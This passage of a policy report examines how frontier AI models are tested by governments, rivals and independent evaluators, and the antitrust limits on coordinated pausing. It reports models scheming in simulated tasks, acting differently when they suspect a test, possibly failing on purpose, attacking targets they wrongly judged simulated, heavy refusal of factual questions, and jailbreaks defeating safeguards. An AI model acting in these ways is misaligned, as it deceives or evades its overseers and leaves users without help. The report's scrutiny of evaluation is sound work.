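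In the American tests, the new model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking puzzles, slightly fewer than the 35% solved by the best comparison model. The British testers also used some private puzzles. On those at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the new model succeeded 36% of the time, against 29% for the best comparison model. In another American test, each model had to improve a machine-learning system and was scored from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the best that humans had achieved. The new model averaged 57% and the best comparison model 48%.

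The model's safeguards did worst in the tests. The American testers got past them in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, but noted that other AI systems had similar weaknesses.

Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October, but the public didn't see them until four weeks after the release. The institutes stressed that they had limited time and resources. Most of their results compare the model with its rivals, so they show whether releasing it would raise the general level of capability, but not whether that level is safe. A new model can have safeguards as strong as its rivals' and still be dangerous if all of those safeguards are easy to defeat.

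By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is a large number for a small body, but it is hard to interpret because CAISI's agreements cover tests before release, assessments after release and other research, and it didn't say how many of the 40 were of each kind. It also didn't list the models or say how often a developer changed something as a result.

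UK AISI has published more. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 frontier systems. When the UK government announced the first edition, it highlighted that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. This suggests that a government can publish useful results without revealing how to defeat a particular product's safeguards.

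### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement alarmed Washington, and the administration began preparing an order on testing. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. President Trump was due to sign a broader version than the one he eventually signed on 21 May, but he postponed the signing. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology industry figures, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

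*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the order that Trump signed on 2 June, makes the tests voluntary. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which developers and officials choose together. This early access is meant to let organisations such as critical infrastructure operators use the model to strengthen their defences before attackers get it.

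The order's 30-day window for government access counts back from a model's release to trusted partners, although the law firm King & Spalding describes it as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government's access could start on 2 August, two months before the public launch. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order.

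The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models the order covers, after consulting other officials. The director uses classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold that the agencies set. The order contains no public definition of a covered model and mentions no amount of computing power. It applies only to cyber dangers, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

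A developer can't look up a classified threshold, so it has to ask the government whether its model exceeds it. Asking is also voluntary, and the companies least likely to ask are those that expect an unwelcome answer. An agreement to test every frontier model would need to reach those companies in particular.

The order also rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or pre-release approval. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was conducting AI model oversight at all and warned that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), thinks the order matters more than its voluntary form suggests because it creates government benchmarks and a review window. The firm also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-release evaluation, but CAISI had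 announced its three new agreements and its total of 40 evaluations four weeks earlier.

The order gives CAISI no explicit role. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and the commerce secretary has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. A developer could therefore have an agreement with CAISI and a separate arrangement under the order, with different testers and rules.

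### What the government has done under the order

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official announced in early August that the agencies had finished the framework on time. The framework's tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. On 4 August, representatives of several technology companies went to Washington to review what Forlini (2026) describes as the current draft, so the text may not have been quite final. Forlini also reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would share the details only with companies that might take part. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

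Because the framework and the threshold are both secret, outsiders can't check whether the NSA has treated two similar models alike, or how much a company has agreed to when it announces its participation. Rival developers may not be able to check either. In the two-company example, when the penalty was moderate, a developer was willing to test only if it thought its rival would probably test too. A secret arrangement does little to give developers that confidence unless the government tells each participant what the others have accepted.

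Mingyan Liu makes a related criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, who receive a valuable head start. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluation standards and that NIST publish criteria for partners. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and many already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

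Liu accepts that another reviewer would add time and cost. The centres could catch technical errors, but they would be less convincing as a check on political pressure because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them.

There are also now fewer independent voices inside the government. Under the order, the NSA's director must consult the national cyber director before designating a model. In November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, temporarily became national cyber director as well, while keeping his intelligence and AI duties, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Trump's nominee for the permanent job was still waiting for Senate confirmation.

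### What companies fear

A company that hands over a model without safeguards is trusting the government with one of its most dangerous products. Anyone who broke into the testers' systems might gain access to the model. To reassure developers, the order sets requirements for access that cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These are sensible areas to cover, but how much protection the requirements provide depends on the details of a framework that has not been published.

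Delay is a more direct commercial cost. UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by 9 November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2. A compulsory 90-day wait would have taken up most of the time between the two. A 30-day wait is easier to accommodate, especially if the developer can run its own final checks at the same time.

Companies may also worry about how politicians will use the results. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof of American dominance and a reason not to rely on foreign AI. Even if the tests were sound, a developer could reasonably wonder what officials would do with poor results from a company they disliked.

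That risk grew in autumn 2026. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), quotes critics who fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both groups could be right, since CAISI could use more money to test more thoroughly and still be unable to publish embarrassing results.

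### What governments lack

CAISI, which the administration has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A planned industry-run standards authority could overlap with CAISI's work.

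CAISI depends on the companies it tests because its staff is small. Developers know how their models work and can supply the right tools, so an uncooperative developer can waste much of a short testing period without openly refusing anything. Testers who expect to need access to the next model may also hesitate to criticise the current one in public. UK AISI has more money but also relies on developers' willingness to cooperate.

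UK AISI's access to American models also depends on the US government. In late September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that UK AISI would not be able to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The Telegraph then reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British before release, but had since dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) called the reversal a sign of a softer stance on international safety work.

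UK AISI soon resumed testing pre-release models, including Claude Mythos 5.2. But the interruption showed that even willing developers may stop cooperating with one government at another's request. A country with no frontier developer of its own has little to bargain with then, except perhaps access to its market.

### When a model suspects a test

More money and better access would not by themselves stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. UK AISI has been tracking this and related trends in its pre-release tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

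In one of the tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Testers therefore rarely saw how the model behaves when it hasn't considered whether it is being tested. The figure doesn't show that 96% of the results were wrong, because a model can consider the possibility without believing it, and a model that believes it is in a test may still behave as it normally would.

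Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but, in the worst case, never when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96% of test runs, it will misbehave in only 0.2% of all test runs. An evaluator who runs 100 tests then has about an 82% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, compared with less than 1% if the model never suspected a test.

Anthropic's own figures are closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Its researchers use tools that read a model's internal signals, and a second AI model scores each test transcript. A high score means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Mythos 5.2 received a high score in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether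 the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much to discount the company's other findings.

A model that believes it is being tested may hide bad behaviour from the evaluator, but it may also do something it would otherwise avoid because it thinks nobody real will get hurt. After the UK AISI incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

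If a model suspected it was being tested, its developer could dismiss an unwelcome result by arguing that the model knew the scenario was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat bad behaviour in such cases as important evidence of a problem. That seems right, because a model that attacks a real target it wrongly believes is fake can do as much damage as one that attacks knowingly.

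Tests of capability are less vulnerable than tests of behaviour to a model suspecting that it is being tested, at least when the model succeeds. If a model breaks into a simulated company network, it has the skill to do so whatever it suspected. A failure is harder to interpret because the model could have failed on purpose. The classified cyber tests under the June order should therefore be fairly reliable when they show that a model is dangerous, but less reliable when they suggest that it is safe.

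Testers have some ways to deal with models' suspicion that they are being tested, but most require more access. Testers can make tests more realistic by copying actual use. With access to a model's internals, known as white-box access, they can also suppress the signals associated with suspicion and see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, though still rarely. Testers can also compare test results with records of how people use the model after release, but those records contain private conversations and the developer controls them. CAISI's agreements cover assessments after release, but it hasn't announced whether they give testers these records or white-box access.

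## Developers testing and informing one another

Government testers depend on developers for tools and for knowledge of how a model works. A rival developer has its own tools and staff who build and test similar models, but it also has a commercial interest in what it finds. Developers have tried cross-testing, in which each company tests the other's models, and several share warnings through an industry body. Some researchers want developers to jointly stop work when one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability. Closer coordination between rivals increases the risk that they break antitrust law.

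### The exchange of summer 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models but left out o3-pro because of a problem with its tooling, according to VentureBeat.

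OpenAI's testers had black-box access to the Claude models through a public API, which lets software send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the filters wouldn't block the test prompts.

One of OpenAI's four groups of tests measured whether a model follows the deploying business's instructions when a user tries to override them. In a simple version, the hidden instructions contained a password, and the simulated user tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores.

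OpenAI also tested the models' resistance to jailbreaks. It took 60 questions that its policies forbid a model to answer and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions. The models that reason step by step before answering, including both Claude models, mostly resisted, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered the forbidden questions more often. The Claude models were most vulnerable to requests rephrased as questions about how people did something in the past.

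The hallucination tests consisted of factual questions, and the models could not search the web. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests, so they rarely made things up but were often unhelpful. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones.

The last group of tests measured scheming, in which a model takes a forbidden action or lies about what it has done. OpenAI ran 13 simulated tasks 100 times each. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that using it would produce a much better result. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and the two companies' models barely differed overall.

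Anthropic's tests covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned. The o3 model behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI found the exchange useful partly because Anthropic had tested situations that OpenAI didn't focus on, such as whistleblowing. This is an advantage of cross-testing, since a developer that misses a danger when training a model may well miss it again when writing the tests.

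### Why the scores are hard to compare

OpenAI had built most of its scheming tests by looking for situations in which its own smaller reasoning models misbehaved. For some of the instruction tests, people found conversations that made particular models fail, and OpenAI replayed them on other models. A Claude model could have done well on these tests and still had weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

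The products also differ in that OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude models lacked. In one test, the model had to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answer. With a developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left these results out of the main comparison to treat both companies' models alike, but that meant testing its own models without a protection that customers can use.

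Automatic grading caused further errors. In one jailbreak test, a landlord who disliked babies, old people and people with disabilities asked how to hide that dislike from prospective tenants. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 told the landlord to apply the same financial criteria to everyone and explained fair housing law, and the grader marked the answer as a failure. After checking many such cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on that benchmark.

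The exchange also came too late to stop or delay the release of the models it covered, since they were all already public. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out. The tests could still help the companies improve later models.

### The second deal

The two companies came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, gives some of the terms: the agreement would have been legally binding, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

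*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan, who writes for investors and relies on other outlets' reporting, suggests that one of two obstacles was distillation, in which a company uses a rival's outputs to train its own model. This explanation seems weak, because anyone who pays for a released model can already collect its outputs, and the draft contract banned the companies from keeping data.

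The other obstacle is liability. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, an injured person can use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said that the liability "would be enormous". The threat of a lawsuit benefits the public because it works like the charge for skipping a test in the two-company example, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to oppose signing. OpenAI and Anthropic already accept written warnings from UK AISI and CAISI, though, so fear of creating written evidence can't fully explain companies' reluctance.

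Ehsan also worries that two dominant companies could certify each other and keep smaller rivals out without making anything safer. Each would have some reason to be lenient, because the other would soon grade its models.

A developer can also test its rivals' models without their agreement. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations designed to bring out harmful behaviour in its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This approach covers developers that would never sign a contract, including Chinese ones. But the tested company doesn't have to lower its filters or respond to the results, and it can cut off the tester's access. Techzine reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access shortly after the 2025 tests over a dispute about terms of use.

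### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023. Its aims include safety research, best practices and independent evaluation, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. These six companies include most of the leading American developers, but not xAI or any Chinese developer.

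In March 2025, all the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information: vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and ways of corrupting a model's training data. If one company discovers a prompt that gets around its filters for biological weapons, it can warn the others, whose models may have the same weakness.

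Companies gain quickly from exchanging safety information and give up little, so the practice is easier to sustain than a promise to delay a product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Outsiders can't tell from the update how often a warning led to a fix, or whether members held back their most serious findings.

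Information about a capability of concern is more sensitive. A company that warns its rivals about one may reveal how far ahead it is, and may show them that something they had thought impossible can be built. Sharing is voluntary, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, so a company can stay silent in the cases where a warning would matter most.

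Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarises the membership conditions from the Forum's website. Members must publicly acknowledge AI safety risks, disclose their guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and support safety research, including third-party evaluations. They must also conduct safety reviews throughout a model's life and be able to delay or suspend its deployment. They commit to at least three years of funding and participation.

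These conditions require a company to be able to delay a model, but don't say when it must do so. They don't set a common test or a minimum level of access for outsiders. The Forum publishes technical reports, including one on third-party assessment in August 2025 and one on cyber risk in February 2026, which advise members but don't add to their obligations. A member could therefore discover a dangerous capability, tell nobody and release the model while remaining in good standing.

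### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose a rule for what should happen after such a discovery. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
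4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put adequate safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. It stops the release and tells its rivals, which stop training models with similar abilities. Researchers find that the danger comes partly from a set of laboratory manuals in the training data. The companies remove the manuals and add filters, and each resumes work when its own model passes a new test.

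The Forum's agreement could already support part of the third step, because it gives companies a confidential way to report capabilities of concern. But it doesn't require them to send these reports or to pause when they receive one.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in what makes a company keep to the pause. To compare them, suppose a company gains 5 units by secretly carrying on while its rivals pause. This figure and those below are invented.

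In the first version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. If the company would lose 2 units from criticism, it does better by carrying on. It may not face criticism at all, because the public may never learn that its model failed a test. Public pressure might work on a company that sells to cautious customers, but probably not on one whose rivals are about to overtake it.

In the second version, the developers agree with one another to pause under certain conditions. If they set a penalty of 8 and there is a 50% chance that the others discover cheating, the expected penalty is 4, so a developer still gains by cheating. A heavier penalty would remove that gain, but companies would be reluctant to accept it, and the agreement would still not bind a developer that refused to sign.

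In the third version, the developers hire a single auditor to evaluate all their models, and every developer pauses if any model fails. The auditor applies one standard, which stops a company from passing its own model with an easy test. If the auditor also raises the chance of catching a cheat to 90%, the expected penalty becomes 7.2 and the company pauses. But the auditor needs continuing access to a company's records and staff to catch it if it keeps training during the pause. Relying on one auditor also means that one poor test would mislead the whole industry.

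In the fourth version, the law requires developers to run evaluations and pause if they find dangerous capabilities. With a fine of 20, even a 30% chance of detection produces an expected penalty of 6, which is enough. A law also binds unwilling companies, but a domestic pause may let a developer in another country take the lead.

All four versions burden the leading developer most, because its models will usually reach a dangerous level first and trigger most of the pauses. If only work close to the dangerous level has to stop, a company a year behind can keep going and catch up. That would give the leader a reason to test less carefully or to describe the danger as narrowly as possible. A pause that stopped everyone would protect the leader's position, but smaller companies might see it as a way to keep them behind.

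### Why a shared test is easier to defend than a shared delay

Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust law as one of the main obstacles to their scheme. Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, restricts agreements between companies that ought to be competing. A European case about diesel cars shows which agreements it tends to allow and which it tends to prohibit.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful gases from diesel exhaust. The European Commission didn't object to them agreeing on a standard filler neck for the tank or discussing the liquid's quality. But the companies also reached an understanding not to compete to clean exhaust better than the law required. In 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

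A shared way to test models is similar to the filler neck. It lets customers compare products and saves each company from inventing the same test, while each company still decides what to build and when to sell it. A joint decision to delay a model takes that choice away and keeps a better product off the market. A safety pause would have a much more respectable aim than the carmakers' deal, but in both, competitors agree to limit how fast technology improves.

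In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as agreements between rivals to fix prices or cut output, without studying their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Courts normally apply this more lenient test to standards.

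Companies can still break the law when they set standards. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court recognised that safety standards can benefit consumers, but only if the process keeps interested companies from biasing the result. It also noted that any product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. An AI testing standard drawn up by a few large developers would face the same suspicion if small or open-weight developers couldn't meet it for reasons unrelated to safety.

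A company can also misuse a safety warning against a rival. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive from a company that made a boiler shut-off device sat on an engineering society's boiler safety committee. The executive helped obtain a letter from the committee that cast doubt on a competitor's device, and the company's salespeople showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable. If OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, they have good reason to agree on methods in advance and to let the tested company reply before publishing the results.

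A joint delay faces a more basic antitrust problem. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the society had barred its members from competing on price for projects, arguing that cheap engineering could lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and companies couldn't defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making almost exactly this claim.

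They might do better to argue that a pause helps competition. If customers would stop buying AI products after a disaster, a short delay to prevent one could increase sales in the long run, and a narrow rule about one proven danger leaves companies free to compete on everything else. That argument is plausible for a two-week delay to fix a specific flaw, but it gets weaker as the pause becomes longer and covers more kinds of research.

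EU law leaves somewhat more room for such arguments. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. But an agreement can be exempt if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and doesn't eliminate competition. Safety improvements could count as benefits to consumers.

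The third condition would be the hardest to meet, because the companies would have to show that no less restrictive measure would do. They could point to the prisoner's dilemma, since acting together may be necessary if a developer that pauses alone loses its customers. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission accepts a similar argument about sustainability, where the first company to adopt a cleaner but more expensive process may be at a disadvantage. It is uncertain whether the Commission would extend this argument to AI safety.

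Under the same guidelines, a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, companies are free not to comply, and everyone can get access to it on fair terms. A voluntary standard is therefore the easiest to defend, but reluctant developers could ignore it, which is a problem for a regime meant to cover the whole industry.

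*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines a range of proposed forms of cooperation and finds potential conflicts with EU competition law that companies can reduce through careful design. For testing agreements, this mostly means keeping commercially sensitive information out of the exchange. Test methods and results for released models are fairly safe to share. Release dates, prices and plans for future models are much riskier, because rivals could use them to coordinate even without a formal agreement. The abandoned 2026 deal, which covered only commercial models and banned keeping data, would have avoided much of this risk.

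Passing the information through an auditor doesn't remove the legal risk, because competitors who coordinate through a middleman can break the law just as they can by meeting directly. The third version of coordinated pausing therefore guards against cheating better than the second but isn't much safer legally. The fourth avoids most of the problem, since a company that pauses because a statute requires it hasn't made a deal with its rivals.

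### What protection companies can get

Developers who want more certainty have several options, each with a large gap.

| Protection | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter or Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advisory opinion | An official view of a plan before it starts | Private plaintiffs can still sue |
| US standards statute of 2004 | Lenient review and no triple damages for standards bodies that notify the government | Doesn't protect the companies taking part |
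| Defense Production Act | An antitrust defence for voluntary agreements sponsored by the government for national defence | The attorney general must find that no less restrictive option would work |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for sharing information about cyber threats | Covers only cyber threats, and Congress gave it an expiry date |
| European Commission guidance letter | An informal view on a new legal question | Doesn't bind the courts |

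The gap in the first row matters because private plaintiffs in the US can win three times their losses. A favourable letter from the Justice Department would make a government lawsuit unlikely, but a customer who believed that a pause had made AI products worse or more expensive could still sue. The 2004 statute could help the planned industry standards authority if the authority's procedures were open and balanced, but its member companies would still need their own defence.

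Companies also have less general guidance since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing safety information, although the Forum had earlier said its own system ensured compliance with antitrust law.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.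 An exemption in a draft bill has no legal effect until Congress enacts it. Even then, an exemption limited to sharing information would cover a warning about a dangerous model but not an agreement to stop building similar ones.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

These questions became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced systems and for antitrust permission to coordinate the slowdown. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the slowdown. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, as Claims Journal reports. He compared the joint work to cooperation between airlines.

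The two companies' positions may be closer than they look. Lehane was talking about coordination on safety, which could mean only sharing methods and warnings, while Amodei wanted rivals to agree to slow down. Airlines share information about faults and accidents, but they can't use safety as an excuse to agree on how many flights to run.

The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a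 coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means protecting an established company from competition.

Ferguson's suspicion of a slowdown is reasonable, because the companies asking for one have the most to gain from freezing the market. The objection is weaker against shared tests, especially if smaller companies can use them cheaply. Neither statement makes clear how the authorities would treat an agreement that covered only testing.

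A private lawsuit has already raised this issue in court. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a claim that the four companies, including SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business, formerly xAI), coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will need evidence of an agreement. Under US law, companies may lobby together for regulation, and similar public statements don't by themselves prove a conspiracy. But executives take a risk when they announce that they will slow down if their rivals do the same, because a court could treat the announcements as an offer and an acceptance.

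The hardest unsettled case is one in which developers adopt a common test and each promises not to release a model that fails it. They could cite *Allied Tube* to defend this as an ordinary safety standard, like a rule against selling faulty wiring, but a plaintiff could cite *Professional Engineers* to argue that it is an agreement to withhold products because competition is dangerous. The outcome would probably depend on how specific the danger is, who writes the test and whether a company can release the model as soon as it fixes the problem. Developers that sell worldwide would also need the promise to be legal under both US and EU law, and approval from one authority wouldn't bind the other.

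## Contracts with independent evaluators

An independent evaluator doesn't sell competing models, so it has less reason than a rival to exploit what it finds. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it can usually test one before release only if the developer invites it. Two of the best-known evaluators are METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models can work without human help, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them.

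### From invitation to publication

The developer's invitation determines what kind of work the evaluator will do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds. In an independent evaluation, outsiders use their own methods to test for a dangerous capability, such as carrying out cyberattacks. In a methodology review, they check how the company ran its own tests. In the third, specialists such as biologists try a model on tasks from their field and rate how much it helps.

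OpenAI chose a methodology review for its open-weight gpt-oss models. It had retrained the models to see how dangerous an attacker could make them, and it thought few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment. The reviewers spent several weeks on the methods and results, and OpenAI changed its retraining process on their advice.

Once invited, the evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement and receives access. By default, OpenAI provides models it intends for the public or for use in products. It also provides unpublished information or versions with fewer safeguards when a test needs them. It offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, though some decline it. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result.

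The terms on publication are stricter. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI published, an evaluator may use its findings in non-commercial research only with OpenAI's prior written approval. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy. Its definition of confidential information covers the outputs of unreleased models and even the terms of the agreement. Under one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets, and they do not apply to results from a version OpenAI has publicly released.

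If an evaluator working under that excerpt finds a serious flaw before launch and OpenAI refuses to let it publish, the evaluator can repeat the test on the released model and publish that result. But it can't warn the public before the launch, and it can't show that the flaw existed if OpenAI has fixed it by then. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ. None of the excerpts guarantees a minimum testing time.

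### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 went well beyond testing one model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

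METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved on an index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

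Readers can check little of this for themselves. The contract let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

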